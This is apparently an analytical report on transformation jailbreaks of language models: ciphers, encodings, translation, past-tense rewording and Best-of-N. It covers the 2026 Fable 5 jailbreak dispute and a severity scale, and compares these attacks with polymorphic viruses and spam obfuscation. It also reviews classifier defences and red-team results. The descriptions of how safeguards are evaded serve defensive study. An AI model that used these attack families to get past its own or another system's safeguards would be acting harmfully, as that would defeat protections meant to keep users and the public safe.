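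xAI wouldn't need a classifier that can read encrypted text to protect Grok's users. Adversa AI recommends controls on what an AI agent can do, such as asking the user before it contacts a new address. Such a control would also stop the same theft if the instructions were in plain English. The delay is therefore weak evidence that encryption is hard to defend against, and better evidence that xAI had not made the repair a priority.

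### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 much faster, after the US government forced the model off the market. It had released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small group of trusted organisations. On June 12 the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

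The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic does not describe the prompts further, so it is unclear whether the researchers reworded forbidden requests or used some other kind of jailbreak.

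The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much the finding mattered. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood it to mean that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak. Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

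Later tests supported that reply. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, also spotted these flaws, and that every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It called the technique a "minor jailbreak" and judged that the Amazon researchers had reached only the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block along with dangerous ones, and had obtained nothing dangerous.

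The technique was a jailbreak by the usual definition, since it got the model to do something its safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. A government could reasonably worry about any hole in the safeguards that separate the two models, even if the first examples were harmless. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those exceptional abilities.

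SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that, in a separate case soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have broken the model with a prompt, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. In the Amazon case, Anthropic accepted that there had been a bypass but disputed its importance.

To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The Miami Herald reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tested and approved the new safeguards beforehand. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead.

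The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in the report and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles a reworded version, which is the first thing an attacker would try.

Eighteen days is a short time for a repair, but it is weak evidence of how fast developers normally work. Anthropic could not sell its newest model until the government was satisfied, and it had help from the Amazon report, government testers and other partners. A few weeks earlier, Rivasseau had struggled to get a reply from Anthropic.

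### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The episode exposed the lack of an agreed way to decide which jailbreaks need an urgent response. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, on which it is working with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

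- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can find out about the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

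A simple, published transformation would tend to score high on ease and discoverability because anyone can look it up and apply it. If it worked on many kinds of request, it would also score high on breadth. Its rating would then depend mostly on capability gain, which varies with the model it is used against. The same cipher could be trivial on a weak model and critical on one that finds vulnerabilities no other tool can. Random ciphers might also qualify for a higher level because they rely on a model's general ability to learn a code.

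Ratings can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0.

The capability-gain rule favours Anthropic's side of the dispute over Fable 5. If weaker models could produce everything in the Amazon report, as Anthropic found, the technique would probably get the lowest rating, CJS-0, unless assessors used their discretion to raise it. Yet the government had considered the jailbreak serious enough to justify taking the model off the market. CJS-0 may be the right rating for the answers the researchers obtained, but assessors would need to test a technique on harder tasks before concluding that it offers attackers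 nothing new.

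## Precedents in polymorphic malware and spam

Long before chatbots existed, antivirus companies and email providers had to stop content that attackers could use software to rewrite endlessly without changing its effect.

### Viruses that change with each copy

A computer virus is a program that attaches copies of itself to other programs. The earliest ones made identical copies, which were easy to find. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, describes how researchers picked out a signature, a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of a virus and was unique to it. Antivirus scanners then searched each program for these signatures.

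Virus writers responded by encrypting the main part of the virus, called the body. A short decryption routine restores the body when the infected program runs, and each new copy usually has a different key. Polymorphic viruses also change the decryption routine. In this simplified illustration, the text "bake bread" stands for the body.

| Kind of virus | One copy | Another copy | What a scanner can match |
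|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | bake bread | bake bread | Everything |
| Encrypted | Go back 1 letter: cblf csfbe | Go back 2 letters: dcmg dtgcf | The instruction to go back |
| Polymorphic | Go back 1 letter: cblf csfbe | Advance 23 letters: ednh euhdg | Nothing |

Scanners could still catch most encrypted viruses by searching for the decryption routine. But these routines were short, often with only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, so a signature might also match a clean program. To check a match, some scanners tried to decrypt the body and inspect it, which often worked because most of these viruses used simple encryption. DecipherGuard similarly tries to decode chatbot prompts before checking them.

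A polymorphic virus contains a mutation engine that generates a new decryption routine for each copy. The routines do the same job with different instructions. Nachenberg reports that some engines could produce "billions of billions of billions" of these routines, too many to list.

### The Mutation Engine

A Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger created the best-known mutation engine. In 1991 he threatened to release a virus with four billion forms, according to Computer Knowledge's *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*. In January 1992 he instead released a tool for other virus writers. Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo* describes it as a ready-made module with instructions for linking it to any virus to make that virus polymorphic. Like a published jailbreak rule, it let people use a disguise they could not have invented.

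Many scanners missed the first virus built with the engine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses*. The better antivirus companies quickly shipped detectors that found 90% to 99% of copies, then replaced those with detectors that found every copy. The missed copies mattered because a virus in a single file can spread again. Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, found that he could search for signs of the engine instead of the individual virus, so one detector could cover many viruses.

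The British antivirus researcher Alan Solomon told the newspaper that the engine was not a threat, but that "the existence of polymorphic viruses is a major pain." More engines appeared during 1993, as Computer Knowledge's *1993 Polymorphics and Engines* records, and a detector for one did not necessarily work on another. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) says that writing the detection routines for a single polymorphic virus often took days or months.

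### Generic decryption

Antivirus companies then found a method that did not require a new program for each engine. Generic decryption lets the virus remove its own disguise:

1. The scanner loads the suspect program into a simulated computer, where it can do no damage.
2. It runs the program from its first instruction. If the program contains a polymorphic virus, the virus's decryption routine restores the body.
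3. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of memory that the program has changed for ordinary signatures.
4. It stops when it finds a virus or decides that it has run the program for long enough.

The method works because a polymorphic virus has to decrypt its body before it can do anything, and the body is the same in every copy. Detection doesn't require knowing how the encryption works. Nachenberg says researchers could now add detection for a new polymorphic virus within minutes or hours.

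The hardest part is deciding when to stop running a program. Running every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses but make the scanner too slow to use. Stopping after 15 instructions would miss viruses that start with instructions that do nothing. Nachenberg compares this decision to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will ever finish.

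A virus could also use instructions that worked only on an older processor, so it would not decrypt itself in a simulation of a newer one. Simulating all of the roughly 20 processor types would again take too long. Nachenberg worked for Symantec, which sold antivirus software, and he gives no detection rates. However, he acknowledges that generic decryption could not detect some classes of polymorphic virus, and that companies still needed handwritten detectors for them.

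### What the theoretical limits cover

Fred Cohen had already proved that no program can detect every possible virus without error. In *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (2003), Spinellis considered the easier task of recognising the mutations of one known virus of limited length. He proved that doing this without error is as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. No known algorithm solves every case of satisfiability in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length.

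His proof constructs a virus that contains a formula S with N variables, a counter c that starts at 0, and a marker s that starts as false. Each time the virus copies itself, it treats the binary digits of c as values for the variables, tests them, and changes its contents as follows:

(s, c) → (s or S(c), c + 1)

The counter stops at 2^N, by which point the virus has tried every combination. For the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", the marker becomes true when the virus tests c = 2, which makes x₀ false and x₁ true. A program with s = true and c = 2^N is a mutation of the original virus only if some combination satisfies S. A perfect detector would have to determine whether the program is such a mutation, so a fast one could also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

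The proof doesn't rule out a good detector that makes some mistakes. Spinellis points out that a detector could flag every program of this general form, whatever the values of s and c. It would run in time proportional to the program's length and would wrongly flag only programs that hardly anyone has a reason to write. The proof also concerns a virus designed to be hard to identify, so it doesn't show that viruses using the Mutation Engine were. Ball's proof about prompt filters has a similar limitation.

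Shellcode is machine code that an attacker injects into a running program through a security flaw. Attackers often encrypt it and put a short decoder in front. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Song, Locasto and colleagues generated 10,000 decoders with each of six engines and measured their variety on a scale where random bytes scored 1.00. The engines scored between 0.07 and 0.91. The weaker ones left the same bytes in every decoder, which a scanner could use as a signature.

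They then searched for ten-byte strings that rewrite nearby memory, somewhat as decoders do. In several weeks they found about two million, with no sign that the supply was running out. The strings had so little in common that Song and colleagues considered it hopeless to model them with signatures or byte statistics. They recommended modelling normal traffic instead and treating anything unusual as suspect.

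This is evidence, but not proof, that such code has no common appearance. Two million is a tiny fraction of the 2^80 possible ten-byte strings, and a string can rewrite nearby memory without being a working decoder. The result also has little bearing on detecting code by its behaviour. The search itself relied on behaviour, since it ran each string in an emulator and tracked what the string did to memory.

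Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos were among those who had already used emulation to detect attacks in network traffic, in *Network-Level Polymorphic Shellcode Detection Using Emulation* (2006). Markatos later reported in a presentation that a detector of this kind had recorded about 1.2 million attacks on four European research and education networks between April 2007 and October 2008. This shows that the approach was practical on real networks, but not how many attacks it missed.

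### Disguised spelling in spam

Early spam filters blocked messages that contained particular words or phrases, so spammers misspelled them. Brian Hayes examined one much-disguised word in American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007). He started from a count by Rob Cockerham, who had listed the characters that could stand in for each of the word's six letters:

3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17 = 62,424 spellings

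Cockerham then allowed any of 192 characters in each of the seven positions before, between and after the letters, which multiplied the total by 192^7 to about 6 × 10^20. Hayes objected that most of these spellings would be unreadable, and estimated that a million or more would be readable.

Spammers used very few of the possible spellings of the word. Hayes read about 10,000 spam messages and found 113 spellings. When he searched for these in the 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years, the ordinary spelling was by far the most common. His filter caught nearly all the messages that contained the word, however it was spelled. This was only one person's mailbox, but it shows that a huge number of possible disguises doesn't necessarily make filtering hard.

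By then, many filters learned from examples of spam and legitimate mail. They gave each word a score based on how often it appeared in spam, then combined the most informative scores in a message. A new misspelling had no score, but the other words could still identify the message as spam. If spammers reused the misspelling, it soon became a sign of spam itself.

### Undoing the disguise

Another approach is to restore the original words before filtering. Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, built a program that finds the dictionary words a string of characters most probably stands for. It combines how common each word is with how likely a spammer is to replace, add or drop particular characters. They estimated these likelihoods from 160 lines of real spam, partly by measuring how similar characters look and sound, so the program could recognise substitutions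 that were not in its examples.

It correctly restored 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8%. It also altered some ordinary words missing from its dictionary, changing "panasonic" to "pan sonic", for example. A version that allowed for unknown words made fewer such mistakes but correctly restored only 92.0% of the disguised words. Lee and Ng did not test whether a spam filter worked better with the restored text.

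Lee and Ng also tried to detect disguised text without restoring it. A simple classifier using features such as word length and the number of unknown words was right 70% of the time, and a more elaborate method reached 84%. Ordinary email also contains misspellings, emoticons and odd web addresses, so unusual text is only a rough sign of spam. They concluded that restoring the words was important. That seems reasonable, but the 93.8% is a success rate for individual words, while the other figures are for classifying lines of text, so they aren't directly comparable.

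Speed was a bigger obstacle. The program processed 240 characters per second, so a 2,400-character message would take ten seconds. According to a presentation published by Virus Bulletin, which tests security products, this was too slow for a company's mail filter. The presentation reported 75% accuracy for a faster method that measures how far a word is from known spam words.

Unicode normalization is much faster, and it can counter a trick that Symantec described. Spammers put unusual characters, such as circled numbers, in web addresses and relied on the recipient's software to convert them to ordinary ones. A filter can apply the same conversion before it checks the address.

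Look-alike letters survive normalization. In SpamAssassin's *Spam filter bypass using homograph letters* (2012), a user reported that the filter caught a spam message in ordinary letters but missed the same message in look-alikes. According to the report, the filter did not check for look-alikes, so the case does not show that such a check would fail.

Filters also came to rely less on the wording of messages. Email providers could block known spammers, check whether a message came from its stated sender, and examine its links. By 2014, filters looked at far more than content and had become "pretty good", according to Virus Bulletin's *Left-to-right override makes a return in spam* (2014). That judgement covers filters as a whole, not the separate contribution of sender and link checks. Spammers still disguised text, in one case with invisible characters that reverse its display direction.

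### How far the comparison goes

The table compares viruses and spam with transformation jailbreaks.

| | Polymorphic virus | Disguised spam | Transformation jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who undoes the disguise? | The virus itself | The recipient or their software | The target model |
| Must this happen before harm occurs? | Yes, the virus has to decrypt its body | Yes, the recipient has to understand the message | Yes, but the model need not write out the plain request |
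| What does a false alarm cost? | Time spent investigating a clean program | A wanted message left in the spam folder | A refused or weaker answer |
| What can the defender check besides content? | What the program does when it runs | The sender and the links | The user's account history, if a provider runs the model |

Generic decryption works because a virus contains everything needed to undo its disguise. CodeChameleon prompts come close to this because they include a decryption function, but a Base64 request relies on the model's existing ability to decode it. The model itself is therefore the closest equivalent to an emulator. *Blind, Not Weak* used it this way, having the model restate each request so that a guard could check the restatement, with mixed results.

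Even a perfect decoder would solve less of the problem for a chatbot than for an antivirus scanner. A decrypted virus body matches a known signature exactly, while a decoded request may be new, so a guard has to judge whether it is harmful. A decoder could still recover a request hidden under several encodings, but a request reworded in the past tense has nothing to decode. Rewordings are more like metamorphic viruses, which rewrite their whole body instead of encrypting it. *Hunting for Metamorphic* describes these viruses as the next challenge for most antivirus products, after polymorphic viruses.

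Spammers have less freedom than jailbreakers because a person has to be able to read their messages, whereas a model can read Base64 that would mean nothing to most people. Jailbreakers also get better feedback, since they see every refusal. Hayes cites John Graham-Cumming's review of attempts to mislead spam filters with irrelevant words, which found that such attempts were likely to succeed only if the spammer could learn which messages got through. Attacks such as Best-of-N also automate the disguise, which few spammers in Hayes's mailbox seem to have done.

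Account history is probably less useful against jailbreaks than sender reputation is against spam. A spammer may need to send a million messages to get a handful of replies, so email providers have plenty of evidence and can tolerate missing a few messages. A jailbreaker may need only one answer, although an attack that takes hundreds of tries gives the provider more evidence.

The advice to model normal content also works for only some transformations. It works for random ciphers, which have few harmless uses in a chatbot. But people write to chatbots in Zulu, ask about the past and share poems, so treating such messages as suspicious would mostly affect legitimate users.

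## Whether closing one transformation closes the class

Generic decryption let antivirus scanners catch viruses in disguises nobody had seen before. The equivalent for chatbots is class closure, where a defence also stops transformations it was not built or trained against. There is a simple argument that developers can't achieve this, and another that a single well-placed check would be enough.

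### The argument that the class stays open

The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers can produce new transformations without limit.
2. A patch stops only the transformations its developer has seen.
3. Safety training does not extend to forms of a request that it did not include.
4. Therefore some transformation will always work.

In July 2026, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the AI security company AISLE, made a similar point about jailbreaks in general. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had just found several jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fort said that patching them "only closes those specific attack instances, not the category as a whole", as Forlini and Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

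The unlimited supply of transformations doesn't by itself show that the class can't be closed, because an unlimited set can share a common feature. For example, prompts that teach a model a random cipher all contain a recognisable lesson in an invented code. Many possible transformations are also useless to an attacker because the model can't read them.

A patch can stop attacks the developer has not seen. In the Rapid Response experiment, a guard trained on one example from each family of attacks also stopped most attacks that used a different version from the same family. The evidence that patches work beyond their own family is weak. R2D2, a model trained against gibberish suffixes, was still highly vulnerable to requests rewritten in the past tense. No study described so far shows that a patch for one family, such as the past tense, stops an unrelated one, such as ciphers, without simply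 making the model refuse more of everything.

Safety training sometimes extends to new forms of harmful requests. For example, GPT-5.5 usually refused requests written in random letter codes. But Gemini 3 Flash answered such requests, so the ability to decode a request is not enough to make a model refuse it.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, supports that conclusion. It compared models' scores on a graduate-level science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into them. It also warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack if users can exchange messages with it in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't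 decode.

A weaker form of the pessimistic argument therefore still holds. If a developer only adds known disguises to the training data, sufficiently different ones will probably keep working.

### The argument that one check is enough

The optimistic argument starts from what the attacker wants:

1. A jailbreak is worth using only if it produces a useful answer.
2. A model can't give a useful answer without working out what the request means.
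3. So something in the system must represent that meaning.
4. A check placed there can judge the request without a list of disguises.

The link between understanding and usefulness is well supported for encodings, since Claude models that decoded jailbroken questions better also answered them more accurately.

However, a model can represent what a request means without representing it as harmful. Probes of small open-weight models detected a signal of harm in Hindi requests even when the models answered them, which supports the optimistic view. The signal faded in Yoruba and Zulu, so a check that relied on it would have less to detect.

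The optimistic argument is much weaker for rewordings, such as past tense or verse, than for ciphers. A past-tense question has no hidden meaning to recover, and o1 often noted that such a question might be harmful before answering it anyway. A check would have to distinguish requests for history from requests for instructions, which can be a matter of judgement even for a person.

### When the answer is disguised too

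An attacker can also ask the model to encode its answer. *LLM Censorship* proves that this can, in principle, always defeat a filter that checks only the output.

The model needs the transformation rule as much as the attacker does, so either the conversation contains the rule or the model already knew it. A classifier that reads the whole conversation and is as capable as the model therefore has the same information. In practice, providers use smaller classifiers to save money, and these may be unable to apply a rule even when the conversation states it.

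A classifier can also flag a user's attempt to set up a secret language without decoding anything, though it will then block people who do this for fun. A probe on the model's internal activity falls outside the proof because it doesn't rely on the text of the answer. However, the probe has to detect the harm in that activity, and an attacker may find wording that makes it fail.

### Constitutional Classifiers

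Anthropic has tested the optimistic argument most thoroughly, at least in public. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed one classifier on the input and another on the output. They trained both from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. For example, one set of rules allows explanations of high-school chemistry but restricts help with acquiring dangerous chemicals.

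A language model without safety training generated harmful and harmless requests and answers based on these rules. The researchers then translated this material, paraphrased it, inserted it into known jailbreaks, and combined these changes. Another program used descriptions of known jailbreaks to generate new attacks. The researchers also included ordinary harmless messages in the training data to limit over-refusal.

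The input classifier learned to block attempts to set up coded communication and requests for answers that nobody could understand without seeing the prompt. After each token the model wrote, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of them got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with a similar level of detail to an unguarded model.

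One attack seemed to succeed because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which shows that a check has to stop the answer as well as detect the harm.

The prototype refused too many requests for ordinary use, so Sharma and colleagues built an improved version and tested it automatically on chemical-weapons jailbreaks kept out of its training data. The guarded model refused more than 95% of these, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

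The best security and over-refusal results came from different systems. People attacked the prototype for thousands of hours, but it was too strict to deploy. The version with low over-refusal faced only automated attacks in this study. The 95% may also overstate how much of the class was closed, because an attack can be absent from the training data and still resemble the translations, paraphrases and jailbreaks in it.

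### Reading the whole exchange

Attackers later got past both classifiers by breaking up requests or disguising answers, because neither evaluated the request and the answer together.

These disguises reduced the quality of the answers, but by very different amounts. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks with Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They concluded that attackers could probably find disguises that did less damage, so the loss of quality was not a reliable safeguard.

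Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier, which replaced the pair, by giving the existing kind of input classifier the model's answer as well as the input. They did not train it on these disguises. It worked partly because a model reassembling a broken-up request often produces text that looks like the ciphers the classifier had already learned to block. This is better evidence that a patch can close the class than any patch based on examples provides, because the improvement came from giving the classifier more text to check.

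The table shows how three versions did against paid attackers. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to at least six of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Attackers' queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Average time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 27 hours, for the four that answered all eight questions |
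| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 100 hours, for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 33 hours, for all five |

The drop from 18.7 to 8.8 may be due to chance. If the first two systems had been equally weak and every query had carried the same small risk, the exchange classifier would still have done this well about a quarter of the time. The two-stage version had the same rate over more queries, which makes a real improvement more likely, but Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the payments for its test. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier, so some of the gain may have come from its size rather than from its access to both the prompt and the response.

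Reading everything with a larger model increased the compute needed to run the classifiers by about 50%. The two-stage version reduces this by having a small model read every exchange and pass the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a better model. The small model uses about a third as much compute per exchange, so the total is roughly 1/3 + 1/10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to use the better model for everything. The small model can flag exchanges more freely because it doesn't block anything itself. With newer models and other efficiencies, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier.

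The final version replaces the small model with a probe that reuses the main model's internal activity, and combines a probe with a separate classifier in the second stage. It uses over 40 times less compute than the original exchange classifier and flagged 0.05% of real user traffic in a trial that did not affect users. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found a way to get all eight answers at a level of detail comparable to what an unguarded model gives.

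This partly supports the optimistic argument. Expert attackers working outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without probes, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. On later Claude models, a few complex ciphers still got past Anthropic's classifier more than half the time, though with a substantial loss of capability. The tests also covered only the most dangerous weapons, where developers can tell harmful from harmless more easily than in most subjects.

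### What a broad jailbreak now costs

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so the time an expert needs is a more informative measure than whether they succeed. Using requests about biological misuse, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while the later one took more than seven hours and a new method, roughly 40 times as much effort.

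The public method's failure to produce a quick jailbreak matters most for transformations, because their appeal is that someone else has already done the work. But this comparison covers only two systems, in one of the best-defended subjects. UK AISI found that some other recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that attacks were often much easier outside biology. Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show a similar gap between published methods and expert work. Timm and colleagues combined known techniques and found no universal jailbreak, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in the same model, often within hours. Some of them worked for long tasks in which the model acted on its own.

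AISI had privileged access to the system, which probably saved it a lot of time, so its results don't show that an ordinary user could do the same. It is also unclear from the published summary whether the attacks used transformations. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held up better at first. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that outside organisations and its own teams had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Defence also required more staff, and in the month before launch the company moved people from other teams to double the number working on the problem. Anthropic still said that making any model fully robust was "probably impossible". It expected many minor jailbreaks and some narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour,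 and hoped to find any universal ones before attackers did.

In November, Anthropic judged its classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Amodei, 2026, quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its CEO announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers. The company's separate six-week delay in pretraining its next model was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

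The pause shows that a safeguard can become inadequate without getting weaker. If a classifier lets through one attack in a thousand, the damage depends on what the model can do. The pause is not evidence that ciphers or translations had started working again, because the quoted passage does not mention transformations.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an AI security company's public record of safety tests, gives a rough idea of how often jailbreaks currently succeed. In November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker would have an even chance of succeeding after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second if tries were independent, which they are not. The attacks also include conversations over several turns as well as single prompts, so these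 rates can't be attributed to transformations.

### Three outcomes

A transformation is closed for good if the system removes the disguise before the model reads it, with almost no effect on ordinary users. If it stops working only because the provider also blocks or alters some harmless messages, it may reopen when the provider relaxes the rule. Otherwise, the most a provider can do is force the attacker to make more tries, use more skill, or accept worse answers.

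The table applies these outcomes to what a well-defended commercial service can achieve now. Many services do less.

| Family | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual token splits | Closed for good | A service that accepts only text always applies the standard split |
| Bold, circled and other styled letters | Closed at a price | Normalization removes them but also damages some mathematical text |
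| Look-alikes from other alphabets, invisible characters | Closed at a price | Filters can remove them, with some risk to other languages and emoji |
| Base64, Morse and other standard encodings | Closed at a price | Programs can decode them, but strict rules also block harmless encoded text |
| Random and composed ciphers | More expensive | Classifiers block most of them, and those that get through reduce the quality of answers |
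| Translation | More expensive | Plain translation often fails on leading models, but combining it with another jailbreak can revive it |
| Past tense, verse and other rewordings | More expensive | There is nothing to decode, and blocking the form would block ordinary questions and poems |
| ASCII art | More expensive | A classifier can still read a plain answer, but recent tests on commercial models are lacking |
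| Best-of-N | More expensive | Each try is less likely to work, but the attacker can keep trying until the provider intervenes |

Random ciphers are the most likely to move to another row. A provider could close them by refusing all conversation in invented codes, which would inconvenience few people, but a classifier would still have to detect the unusual codes that now get past it.

Translation and rewording are too common for a provider to block outright. It can't refuse to talk to people in Zulu or answer questions about the past, so it has to improve how well its models and classifiers judge meaning. It can make large progress this way without solving the problem for good. In Franco's tests, a single persuasive rewrite almost never worked on Claude Fable 5 but worked more often on the newer Fable 5.1, though the two tests used different attacking models.

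Developers can also refine a defense that closes a whole class of jailbreaks so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. Fable 5 launched with a very broad biology classifier because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's constitution, with advice from experts, to describe in detail the harmless uses it should allow. Anthropic can also adjust the safety margin around its cybersecurity rules. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index that tests whether models refuse harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, while still answering harmless ones.

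Some companies could block many more of these attacks with methods that already exist. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards with its leaderboard, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says other developers already use every defence in the standard in their products. The large differences between providers are therefore partly due to how much they invest in safeguards, as AISI also concluded.

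None of these outcomes holds for an open-weight model that people run themselves, because they control the safeguards around it. AISI notes that they can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, which makes a transformation unnecessary.
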